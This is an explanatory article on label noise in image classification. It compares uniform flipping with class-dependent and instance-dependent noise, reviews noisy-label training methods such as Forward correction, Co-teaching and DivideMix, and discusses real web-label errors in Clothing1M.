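# Uniform label flipping versus instance-dependent label noise in the evaluation of noisy-label algorithms

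## Three kinds of label noise and how noisy-label algorithms are compared

Label noise means wrong labels in a classifier's training data. An image classifier, today usually a neural network, learns from labeled images to assign each new image to one class from a fixed list. Noisy-label algorithms are training methods meant to produce an accurate classifier even when some of those labels are wrong. Researchers mostly compare these methods by taking a dataset with reliable labels, deliberately corrupting a chosen share of them, training each method on the result, and measuring accuracy on test images with uncorrupted labels. The oldest way of corrupting labels picks the images at random. Human annotators make more mistakes on some images than on others, so the method that is most accurate under random errors may not be the most accurate under human errors.

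### Why training labels are wrong

Having experts label every image in a large dataset is too expensive, so dataset builders use cheaper sources. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two popular ones. Builders can hire non-experts through crowdsourcing, or they can enter a keyword in a search engine and use it as the label for every image returned. These sources produce many wrong labels. The noise rate is the share of training examples whose label is wrong, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 8.0% to 38.5% in real-world datasets.

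Carelessness accounts for only part of this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten members of annotation teams, and identified error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator as distinct sources of trouble. All five can appear in a finished dataset as a label that differs from the truth, but they call for different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes a related distinction with a statistical model that splits labelling outcomes into parts due to the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the annotation.

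Some of these sources question whether an image has a single correct label, and Harvey and colleagues warn that the truth may be unknown or contested. Noisy-label benchmarks usually assume instead that every image has exactly one correct label, called the clean label, and count any other label as noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) spells out this set-up.

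### Uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Let x be an image, y its clean label, ỹ its label in the training set, and K the number of classes. The transition matrix T is a K × K table whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image with clean label i has training label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entries Tᵢᵢ are the probabilities of a correct label. The running example has ten classes, including cat and dog, and two photographs of cats, one sharp and one badly blurred.

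Uniform flipping, also called symmetric noise, needs a single number, the noise rate τ:

Tᵢⱼ = 1 − τ when j = i, and Tᵢⱼ = τ / (K − 1) when j ≠ i.

Under uniform flipping at a rate of 20%, every cat photograph keeps the label "cat" with probability 80% and receives each of the nine wrong labels with probability about 2.2%, so "airplane" is as likely a mistake as "dog".

Class-dependent noise allows any table whose rows sum to 1:

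P(ỹ = j | y = i) = Tᵢⱼ.

In class-dependent noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class, so a cat can be mislabeled as a dog but never as an airplane. The best-known version, called asymmetric noise, comes from Patrini and colleagues, who moved labels between similar classes: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog into each other. They defend the model as an approximation for classes that non-experts cannot tell apart in any image, such as breeds of dog. Under this model, a sharp image of a cat and a blurred one are still equally likely to be labeled as dogs.

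Instance-dependent noise removes that restriction by giving each image its own table:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = Tᵢⱼ(x).

Under instance-dependent noise, a blurred photo of a cat can have a higher chance of a wrong label than a sharp one. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, also use blurred images as an example of harder cases. They add a variable for the annotator, since more expert annotators make fewer mistakes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) likewise treats difficult, ambiguous and degraded images as more likely to receive wrong labels.

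Each definition includes the one before it as a special case. If T(x) is the same table for every image, instance-dependent noise becomes class-dependent noise. If that common table has 1 − τ along the diagonal and τ / (K − 1) everywhere else, class-dependent noise becomes uniform flipping. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes a similar progression for two-class problems, in which the corruption may depend on more information at each step. Statisticians call the three kinds of noise noisy completely at random, noisy at random, and noisy not at random, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) relates these terms to the transition matrix.

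The table below gives the running example with invented numbers. In it, half of all cat photographs are blurred, and the noise rate among cats is 20% throughout.

| Kind of noise | Sharp cat | Blurred cat | Average over all cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flipping | cat 80%, each other class 2.2% | cat 80%, each other class 2.2% | cat 80%, each other class 2.2% |
| Class-dependent | cat 80%, dog 20% | cat 80%, dog 20% | cat 80%, dog 20% |
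| Instance-dependent | cat 98%, dog 2% | cat 62%, dog 38% | cat 80%, dog 20% |

The last two rows have the same average, so both datasets contain the same number of cats labeled "dog", although in one of them nearly all the errors are on blurred pictures. A fair test of whether this matters therefore needs a simpler noisy dataset as a control, with the same noise rate or, better, the same average transition matrix. Uniform flipping at 20% matches only the noise rate.

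### What the methods do in training

The baseline is plain training, listed in papers as CE (for cross-entropy) or ERM (for empirical risk minimisation). The network outputs a probability for each class, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p(ỹ | x), which is small when the network gives high probability to the label in the training set. An optimiser goes through the images in small random batches and adjusts the network's weights after each batch to lower the loss; one full pass is an epoch. The loss is computed the same way whether the label is true or false. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network this way on data with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class even for many mislabelled images, and only later memorised the wrong labels, meaning that it learned to predict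 them.

Loss correction builds the transition matrix into the loss. In the Forward method of Patrini and colleagues, the network's output p stands for the probabilities of the clean classes, and T converts it into probabilities for the noisy labels before the comparison with the label in the training set. For an image with label i the loss becomes

−log Σⱼ Tⱼᵢ pⱼ.

Suppose the network gives a photograph 95% for cat and 5% for dog, the label is "dog", and cats and dogs swap labels 20% of the time. The ordinary loss is −log 0.05, about 3.0. The Forward loss is −log (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = −log 0.23, about 1.5, because T accounts for cats mislabelled as dogs. T is usually unknown, so training takes two stages. A first network learns from the noisy labels with the ordinary loss. For each class i, the procedure then finds an image that this network labels i with very high confidence, treats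 it as a perfect example of the class, and copies the network's probabilities for that image into row i of the estimated T. A second round of training uses the corrected loss.

Robust losses and regularisers change the training objective without estimating T. Some replace cross-entropy with another function, such as the mean absolute error. Early-learning regularisation (ELR), from Liu and colleagues, keeps cross-entropy and adds a term:

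loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

Here t is a running average of the network's past predictions for the image, ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum of the class-by-class products of p and t, and λ sets the strength of the term. The logarithm falls as the current prediction agrees more closely with the past ones, so minimising the loss keeps the network close to its early predictions. If those predictions for the blurred cat favoured "cat", the term counteracts the wrong "dog" label. It also keeps correctly labelled images influencing training after the network has fitted them and their cross-entropy gradient has faded. A larger version, ELR+, adds a second network, averaging of network weights over time, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

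Sample-selection methods try to train only on the correctly labelled images. Most use the small-loss rule, which assumes that images with low loss early in training have correct labels. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks of the same design from different random starting points. In every batch, each network selects the images on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network updates its weights on that selection. This exchange is meant to stop a network from reinforcing its own mistakes. Selection starts with nearly the whole batch and tightens over the first ten epochs until the share kept equals one minus the noise rate. At a noise rate of 45%, for example, about 70 images remain from a batch of 128. The experiments supply the method with the true noise rate, which researchers must estimate when it is unknown.

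*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) keeps the suspect images and discards only their labels. After a warm-up of plain training, it fits two bell curves to the losses of all training images, one for low losses and one for high, and uses them to estimate the probability w that each image's label is correct. Images with w above a threshold, usually 0.5, form a labelled set, and the rest form an unlabelled set. Two networks run side by side, and each trains on the division that the other produced. They then use semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. For labelled images, the method replaces the label with a mixture of w parts the original and 1 − w parts the network's prediction. For unlabelled images, it guesses a label by averaging the predictions of both networks. The networks then train on blends of images from both sets. When the noise is class-dependent,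 DivideMix also penalises overconfident predictions during warm-up, because the network otherwise fits the wrong labels too quickly for the two curves to separate.

### The standard experiment

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes a dilemma in testing these methods on real annotation errors. Researchers can add synthetic noise to clean data and keep a clean test set, but the errors may not resemble real ones, or they can use a naturally noisy dataset and measure accuracy against noisy test labels. Most papers choose synthetic noise, which also lets the experimenter set the noise level.

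Comparisons of noisy-label algorithms usually start with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a larger collection of tiny web images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training and test images but 100 classes, arranged in 20 groups of related classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

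The experimenter first chooses a transition matrix and a noise rate, then draws a new label for every training image from the matrix row for its original class. Test labels stay unchanged. The experimenter then uses each method to train a network on the same kind of corrupted data, ideally with the same architecture, and may hold back part of the training set to choose settings such as λ. Methods are compared by the percentage of test images the trained network classifies correctly, though papers differ on which epoch's accuracy they report. Careful studies repeat the procedure with fresh random noise; Liu and colleagues average over five draws in their main comparison of losses. The results go in a table of methods by noise settings, typically uniform flipping at 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% and class-dependent noise at 40%, and the method with the highest accuracies counts as the best.

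The percentages at the head of such a table can mean different things. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes uniform flipping in which the random replacement may be the correct class from uniform flipping in which it may not. The main DivideMix experiments allow the correct class. With ten classes, one replacement in ten then restores the clean label, so a nominal 90% leaves about 81% of the labels wrong. The gap is larger for class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10. The scheme of Patrini and colleagues changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a nominal 40% corrupts about 20% of the dataset. Comparing kinds of noise at the same rate therefore requires counting the labels that are actually wrong.

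Labels treated as clean also contain errors. Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and asked five crowd workers about each. They confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 5.85% of the CIFAR-100 test set. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag. Gu and colleagues argue that such errors are too few, compared with the noise that experimenters inject, to change conclusions. This argument is convincing for CIFAR-10 but weaker for CIFAR-100, where competing methods can score within a point or two of each other.

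Uniform flipping remains the baseline because, according to Li and Zhu, it is simple and easy to generate, even though it does not reproduce realistic errors. The methods in the table rely on assumptions about those errors. Forward uses one matrix for all images, and Co-teaching and DivideMix rely on wrong labels producing higher losses than correct ones. A blurred photo of a cat labeled "dog" fits both assumptions less well than a sharp photo of a cat labeled "airplane". Results under uniform flipping therefore leave open whether the methods would rank the same under a different kind of noise at the same rate.

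## What uniform flipping makes easy for an algorithm

Uniform flipping comes from learning theory. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced it in 1988 for problems with two classes, under the name random classification noise, and asked whether a learner that sees only the noisy labels can still find a good classifier. Diochnos explains why it can. Suppose a candidate classifier is wrong on a fraction r of examples and the noise flips a fraction τ of the labels. The classifier disagrees with a noisy label when it errs and the label is intact, or when it is right and the noise has flipped the label. The two cases together have probability

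r(1 − τ) + (1 − r)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)r.

When binary labels are flipped uniformly at rate τ, a classifier with true error rate r disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of τ + (1 − 2τ)r. This rate grows with r as long as τ is below one half, so the classifier with the fewest expected disagreements also has the fewest true errors. As τ approaches one half, the factor 1 − 2τ shrinks towards zero, and the learner needs more examples to tell a good classifier from a slightly worse one. The guarantee concerns the amount of data needed, not computing time. Diochnos shows that finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can be computationally hard even for simple rules.

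Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used random labels to test how much a network can memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced the label of each CIFAR-10 image, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random. Their networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every value of p, while test error rose steadily as p increased. Without regularisation, one network reached 100% training accuracy on both true and entirely random labels, but its test accuracy was about 86% with true labels and about 10%, the level of guessing, with random ones.

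Later papers used this corruption to compare training methods. In 2018, Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching at uniform rates of 20% and 50%, and also under "pair flipping", a class-dependent scheme that relabels 45% of each class as the next class in the list. Li and colleagues extended the uniform rates to 80% and 90% in the 2020 DivideMix paper.

Uniform flipping is simple, gives researchers control over the noise rate, and lets them know the clean labels. Han and colleagues could therefore count how many of the images that Co-teaching selected had correct labels, which is impossible on a dataset whose errors are unknown. Although *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) argues for studying instance-dependent noise, it credits the rapid progress on class-dependent noise, which includes uniform flipping, partly to the ease of generating it. Uniform flipping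 also allows mathematical guarantees that more general noise does not.

Still, the DivideMix results already showed two earlier methods changing rank between two kinds of noise at nearly the same true rate, about 18% for nominal 20% uniform flipping and about 20% for class-dependent noise. Under uniform noise, M-correction, which fits a mixture model to the losses, reached 94.0% accuracy, against 92.9% for Meta-Learning, which searches for noise-tolerant network weights. Under class-dependent noise, M-correction reached 87.4% and Meta-Learning 89.2%. The gaps are small and the tables give no spread across repeated runs, so this is weak evidence on its own. The difference was larger when Li and colleagues removed the step of DivideMix that blends a suspicious label with the network's own prediction. Best accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less at nominal uniform rates of 20% and 50%, but accuracy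 fell by 5.7 points under class-dependent noise, so an experimenter who tested only moderate uniform flipping would have concluded that the step had no benefit.

### Why the most likely class stays the same

The argument for two classes extends to any number. Let p be the probability that an image's clean label is a particular class, such as cat, and let K be the number of classes. The noisy label can be "cat" because the clean label was "cat" and survived, which has probability (1 − τ)p. It can also be "cat" because the clean label was something else and the flip happened to land on "cat", which has probability (1 − p)τ / (K − 1). Adding the two gives the probability q of a noisy "cat" label:

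q = τ / (K − 1) + (1 − τK / (K − 1)) × p.

The first term is the same for every class, and the second multiplies every class's clean probability by the same number. If that number is positive, the noise brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. It is positive when τ is below (K − 1) / K, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. At that rate, every label is equally likely whatever the image shows, so the labels carry no information.

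With ten classes and 40% of labels wrong, the formula becomes q = 0.044 + 0.556p. An ambiguous photograph that is a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30% then gets the noisy label "cat" with probability 43%, "dog" with probability 21%, and each of the other eight classes with probability 4%. A learner that estimated these noisy probabilities accurately and chose the largest would answer "cat", as it would with clean labels, even if it did not know τ or that the labels were noisy.

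Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a corresponding theorem for plain training. If a network's estimates of the noisy probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, its error converges to the lowest error any classifier could achieve, for every τ below (K − 1) / K. An earlier guarantee, for a simple network whose training stops early, covered rates only up to 1 / (4(K − 1)), or about 3% with ten classes. The convolutional networks that Priebe and colleagues trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 lost accuracy slowly until the rate approached 90%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves noise tolerance up to the same (K − 1) / K threshold for a family of training objectives that includes cross-entropy, with any network architecture,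 and therefore rejects the common statement that cross-entropy is not robust to uniform flipping.

These theorems describe a learner that recovers the noisy label probabilities from unlimited data, so they are compatible with experiments in which plain training does badly. In the DivideMix comparison, plain training on CIFAR-10 with nominal 50% uniform noise peaked at 79.4% accuracy and ended at 57.9%. A network that has memorised 50,000 labels predicts, for each training image, the label that image received. Under uniform flipping, much of a noisy-label method's contribution is therefore to prevent memorisation. The method does not have to find out which class is right, because the most common label among similar images is already the right one.

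Uniform flipping is unusual in this respect even among kinds of noise that ignore the image. Suppose that 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and dogs are always labelled correctly. The ambiguous photograph above now has a noisy "cat" probability of 0.6 × 70% = 42% and a noisy "dog" probability of 58%, so the best guess from noisy data is "dog", which is wrong. For two classes with different and unknown noise rates α and β, Priebe and colleagues give a limiting error that can be 1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β)) times the lowest possible error. Rates of 20% and 0% give a factor of about 1.7. Unambiguous photographs don't have this problem, since a cat with p = 100% still has a noisy "cat" probability of 60%.

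### Networks trained on mostly random labels

The same formula explains the results of Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they kept all the clean training examples and added many randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels per clean one, a small convolutional network still classified more than 90% of MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a deep network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

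With 100 uniformly random labels for every clean one on MNIST, about 89% of all labels are wrong, just under the 90% at which all ten labels would be equally likely. A digit's correct label has a probability of about 10.9%, and each wrong one about 9.9%. That one-point difference is enough if the network sees enough examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that, within a batch, the weight updates from random labels roughly cancel because they point in different directions, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches did make their networks more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

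The number of correct labels matters at least as much as the noise rate. With ten random labels per clean one, about 82% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. The nominal 90% setting in the DivideMix paper has almost the same share of wrong labels, yet plain training there peaked at only 42.7% accuracy. The networks and training settings differed, but so did the number of correct labels. Flipping labels in a fixed set of 50,000 images leaves only about 9,500 correct ones at that noise rate, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept every clean label. In their MNIST experiments, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

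The design of these experiments limits what they show about real annotation errors. Each image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones, so the labels for a given image were mostly noise with a slight bias towards the correct one. On MNIST, using new images for the random labels gave essentially the same result. The researchers also tried noise that favoured particular wrong classes, at 20 noisy labels per clean one, and found little loss of accuracy until the most common wrong label became almost as likely as the correct one. In all these experiments, though, the wrong label could depend on the image's class but not on the image itself, so images that were hard to recognise were no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones.

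### The same 200 errors in different places

An invented dataset shows why that restriction matters. It contains 1,000 photographs of cats, 750 sharp and 250 badly blurred, and 200 of the labels are wrong. The table shows the expected labels for three ways of distributing the errors.

| Where the 200 errors fall | Labels on 750 sharp cats | Labels on 250 blurred cats | Most common label on blurred cats |
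|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flipping | 600 cat, about 17 for each of nine other classes | 200 cat, about 6 for each of nine other classes | cat |
| Class-dependent, cat to dog | 600 cat, 150 dog | 200 cat, 50 dog | cat |
| All on blurred cats, all "dog" | 750 cat | 50 cat, 200 dog | dog |

With uniform flipping, "cat" outnumbers each wrong label by more than thirty to one among the blurred photographs of cats. A network that treats similar pictures alike will learn the right answer for them unless it memorises the exceptions. In the last row, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones four to one on the blurred photographs. These wrong labels are all "dog", and they occur with blur, which the network can detect. The network can therefore learn to classify blurred cats as dogs, as it would learn any other pattern in the data. It would then misclassify a quarter of all cats, although only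 a fifth of the labels were wrong.

Collecting more data from the same source does not help in the last row. With 10,000 photographs, blurred cats would have 2,000 "dog" labels and 500 "cat" labels, giving the network more evidence for the false rule. With uniform flipping, a larger sample would make the correct labels more likely to stay in the majority. The second and last rows have the same average transition matrix, since 20% of cats become "dog" in both, so two noisy datasets with the same average matrix can differ in difficulty.

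Noise can depend on the image without doing this damage. In the earlier example of instance-dependent noise, blurred cats keep the label "cat" 62% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common one among them. The damage occurs when a wrong label becomes more common than the right one in some recognisable group of images.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with wrong labels placed on the images that another network had trouble classifying. These networks fitted the noisy training labels more easily than networks trained with uniform flipping at the same rate, and their best test accuracy during training was much lower. Test accuracy still peaked before the networks had memorised all the training labels, but the gap between the peak and the final value was smaller, so a method that works by stopping at the peak has less to gain.

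### A transition matrix for every image

Loss correction needs the transition matrix T, and researchers usually estimate it from anchor points. An anchor point for class i is an image that belongs to class i with certainty. For such an image all the clean probability sits on one class, so the noisy probabilities are simply the entries of row i:

P(ỹ = j | x) = Σₖ Tₖⱼ(x) P(y = k | x) = Tᵢⱼ(x).

Under uniform or class-dependent noise, the Forward method can estimate the whole table T from one good anchor point per class. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Part-dependent Label Noise* that under instance-dependent noise, an anchor point reveals a row of T(x) only for that image. A sharp image of a cat shows how annotators label sharp images of cats, but not how they label blurred ones.

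Without further assumptions, noisy labels cannot determine the transition matrix T(x). With ten classes, even unlimited noisy data determine only nine independent numbers for a given image, the probabilities of its noisy labels. The unknowns are nine clean-label probabilities and 90 free entries of T(x), so many combinations produce the same noisy data.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives a small example in which the ambiguity changes the best answer. The example has three kinds of instance, a, b and c, and two labels, positive and negative. Instance a is always positive and c is always negative, so both classes have anchor points, and only b is uncertain. With the noise parameter set to 0.5, the example works out as follows.

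- In one version, b is positive with probability 2/3, and a quarter of its positive labels flip to negative. A noisy label on b is then positive with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.
- In the other version, b is positive with probability 1/3, and a quarter of its negative labels flip to positive. A noisy label on b is then positive with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

The best prediction for b is "positive" in the first version and "negative" in the second, but the noisy data are identical, so no algorithm can tell the two apart from any number of noisy examples. Im and Grigas use this construction to prove that, in the worst case, every method has an error at least ρ/16 above the lowest possible, where ρ bounds the sum of the two flip rates on any instance. They also prove that simply minimising the error on noisy labels gives an error at most 3ρ above the best in the class of models used,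 plus a term that vanishes with more data. They conclude that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary without further assumptions. However, the constants 3 and 1/16 differ by a factor of 48, which leaves plenty of room for one method to beat another on a particular dataset.

Researchers therefore add assumptions or information. Xia and colleagues list several examples from earlier work, such as symmetric matrices, upper bounds on the noise rates, or extra information about each label, and note that the assumptions are hard to check in practice. They propose instead that noise depends on the parts of an image. They approximate T(x) by a weighted average of a few matrices, one per part, and take the weights from the mixture of parts that best reconstructs the image. This makes the problem solvable, but it requires at least as many anchor points per class as there are parts, and it assumes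 that the parts influence annotators in the same proportions as they make up the image.

Estimating the transition matrix can fail even when a single matrix correctly describes the noise. In the Co-teaching experiments on CIFAR-10, Forward correction was the best method under 20% uniform flipping, with 84.6% accuracy. Under 45% pair flipping, its accuracy was 6.6%, below random guessing, while plain training reached 49.5%. Han and colleagues attribute the method's failure on such noise to its heavy reliance on a correct estimate of the matrix.

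### When wrong labels are easy to fit

The small-loss rule does not need a matrix and relies instead on the order in which networks learn. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks can memorise noise but tend to learn simple patterns first. Han and colleagues infer that a network early in training has not yet fitted the wrong labels, so examples with those labels still have a high loss.

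Uniform flipping suits this reasoning. A randomly chosen wrong label has no connection with the picture, so the network can fit it only by memorising that picture. Suppose a network early in training gives a sharp picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. The loss is then −log 0.9, about 0.1, for the correct label and −log 0.011, about 4.5, for any wrong one. Almost any threshold between these values separates correct labels from wrong ones. Han and colleagues, criticising an older selection method, write that "noisy labels are evenly spread across the whole space of examples", which is true of the noise in their experiments.

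In the last row of the table, wrong labels can have lower losses than correct ones. A network that has learned the proportions of the labels given to blurred cats gives each one an 80% probability of being a dog. Each of the 200 wrong labels then has a loss of −log 0.8, about 0.2, and each of the 50 correct ones −log 0.2, about 1.6. The rule discards the correct labels first, and every label it keeps for blurred cats is wrong. Co-teaching, which trains two networks that select examples for each other, gives limited protection because both networks can learn the same false pattern. DivideMix would move the 50 correctly labelled photographs to its unlabelled set and probably assign them the label "dog".

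The rule could still work if it is applied early in training. If a network first learns what a cat is from the 750 sharp photographs and applies this to the blurred ones, the "dog" labels will have a high loss for the first few epochs, and a selection made then would remove them. Whether this happens depends on how much the blurred cats resemble the sharp ones and how quickly the network learns the false pattern. Several groups have since measured the rule's failures on degraded and medical images. The rule has some difficulty even with class-dependent noise, which is why DivideMix needs an extra penalty during warm-up.

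Early-learning regularisation depends on timing too, since it helps only if the network's early predictions are right.

### What perfect selection leaves out

Chen and colleagues show that even a selection method that keeps exactly the correctly labelled images can be insufficient. Under class-dependent noise, these images are a random sample of their class, so training on them gives the same result as training on a smaller clean dataset. Under instance-dependent noise, they may not be a random sample. Their support (roughly, the set of images that have some chance of occurring) may be smaller than that of the whole class. If it is, a classifier trained on them gets no information about part of the input space, however large the dataset becomes.

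In the 1,000-photograph example, perfect selection keeps 750 sharp cats and 50 blurred ones, so blurred cats fall from 25% of the class to about 6%. The support shrinks in the strict sense only if some images have no chance of a correct label, as would happen if annotators called every blurred cat a dog. Chen and colleagues give the example of images near the boundary between classes being more likely to receive wrong labels, which by itself only makes such images rarer among the clean ones. A classifier could still learn them with enough data or with extra weight on the rare images. In a dataset of fixed size, though, keeping only a few of the hardest images may do nearly as much harm as removing them all.

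Under uniform flipping, an algorithm can gain accuracy by discarding more images than are mislabeled. When Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on MNIST with 20% uniform noise, dropping a share of images equal to the noise rate gave 97.3% accuracy, and dropping one and a half times that share gave 99.4%. Removing more of the wrong labels evidently helped more than losing correct ones hurt. At 50% noise, the same excess reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 79.4%.

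DivideMix keeps the suspect images but discards their labels, so blurred cats stay in the training set and the gap in coverage is avoided. Their new labels come from networks that learned mostly from sharp cats, so the method's success depends on how well those networks recognise blurred ones.

### Noise that varies within limits

Some kinds of instance-dependent noise are provably harmless to an ideal learner. For two classes, positive and negative, let p(x) be the probability that image x is truly positive, q(x) the probability that its noisy label is positive, and ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) the chances that a positive or negative label flips. Then

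q(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) p(x) + ρ₋(x).

If both classes have the same flip rate ρ(x) on a given image, this becomes

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (p(x) − ½).

The two sides have the same sign whenever ρ(x) is below one half. Even if flip rates were 5% on sharp images and 45% on blurred ones, the most likely class would remain correct everywhere. Im and Grigas credit this result to Menon and colleagues (2018).

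Learning theorists have long studied conditions of this kind. Massart noise, one of the models that Diochnos presents, lets each example have its own flip rate, up to a fixed limit below one half. If each image also has one definite true class, as noisy-label benchmarks assume, the correct label remains the more likely one for every image, even when the two classes have different flip rates. The looser Tsybakov condition allows cases arbitrarily close to an even split between the classes but limits how common they are. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, state it for the clean probabilities, requiring the share of images with p(x) within t of one half to be at most a constant times a power of t.

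In the three-instance example of Im and Grigas, no flip rate exceeds 25%, which is within the limit of one half, and the clean probabilities satisfy a Tsybakov-type condition. The example is still unlearnable because the true class of b is uncertain and the flip rates differ between the classes. The 1,000 cat photographs each have a definite true class, but they fail because blurred cats have a flip rate of 80%, well above what Massart noise permits.

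The problem can still be solvable at a flip rate of 80% if the rates are known. Zhu and colleagues require only that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) be below 1 for every image. The best decision is then to answer "positive" when q(x) exceeds ½ − (ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) / 2, a cutoff that varies by image. Suppose annotators call 80% of blurred cats dogs and 10% of blurred dogs cats. The cutoff for blurred pictures is then 15%, so a picture with a noisy "cat" probability of 20% should count as a cat. Zhu and colleagues estimate the rates from a small set of examples with both a noisy label and an expert's label, and apply the method to diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. One version of their method asks an expert to label an image when the estimate leaves it too close to the cutoff.

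## Labels collected from the web: Clothing1M and controlled web noise

Errors concentrated in a recognisable group of images can teach a network a false rule, whereas random errors leave the correct label in the majority in every group. Researchers can check whether real errors are concentrated this way in Clothing1M, a large dataset of clothing photographs, because its creators corrected part of it by hand and have both the original and true labels for those images.

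Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, collected more than a million photographs from shopping websites, along with the sellers' text around them. They defined 14 classes, such as T-shirt, sweater and down coat, and gave an image a class label if its text contained keywords for that class alone. Images with ambiguous text were discarded. They then checked 72,409 labels by hand and corrected the wrong ones. In that subset, 61.54% of the original labels were right, but the errors were very uneven across classes. For example, about 62% of sweaters were mislabeled "knitwear".

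Xiao and colleagues also noticed that mislabelled garments, such as hoodies sold as windbreakers or jackets, shared visual features. They attributed this to sellers' individual habits in naming clothes. They built a model in which each image has its own probability of carrying a correct label, a randomly wrong one, or a plausible but wrong one. With help from the corrected labels, it reached 78.24% accuracy on the clean test set, against 76.22% for a method that used one transition matrix for all images and 75.30% for the same network without a noise model. The advantage disappeared when they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with synthetic class-dependent noise, so the synthetic data alone would have given no reason to model each image. The two noise models reached 69.81% and 69.73% at a 30% noise rate, and the single matrix was slightly ahead at 50%.

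### Testing whether the errors depend only on the class

Chen and colleagues turned this observation into a statistical test. Suppose that the noise on Clothing1M is class-dependent, so that one transition matrix T describes every image. Take any network and ask how often it can predict the noisy label of an image it has never seen. For images of true class i, the noisy label is a random draw from row i of T, and nothing in the picture helps to predict the draw. The best strategy is to recognise the class and always answer with the most common label in its row, which is right with probability maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of the data, then every network has an expected error of at least

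1 − Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ.

In the earlier example where 20% of cats receive the label "dog", this floor is 20% for cats, because even a perfect cat recogniser cannot predict which cats the noise has relabelled.

Chen and colleagues took T from the confusion matrix that Xiao and colleagues published and the class shares from about 14,000 corrected images. The floor came out at 0.3817. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 500,000 randomly chosen images with their noisy labels and tested it on the noisy labels of the other 500,000. Its error was 0.1605. (Chen and colleagues call this number a validation accuracy, but they use it as an error rate in the formula, and the argument only works if it is one.)

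The error is therefore 0.2212 below the floor. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent results can stray from its expected value by chance. For m test images, the probability of an error at least ε below the floor is at most e^(−2mε²). With m = 500,000 and ε = 0.2212,

2 × 500,000 × 0.2212² ≈ 48,929, and e^(−48,929) ≈ 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

Chance does not explain the gap, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the noise on Clothing1M depends on the image.

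The result implies more than that, because the test detects only one kind of dependence. If sharp cats keep their label 98% of the time and blurred cats 62% of the time, "cat" is still the best guess for both, and the error stays at the 20% floor. A network can get below the floor only if the most common noisy label differs between recognisable groups of images within the same true class. Noise of this kind can teach a network a false rule, and it seems to be widespread. The network agreed with about 84% of the held-out labels, while only about 62% of labels are correct. It must therefore have reproduced a wrong label on at least 22% of the images, which is more than half of all the wrong labels.

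### What the test takes for granted

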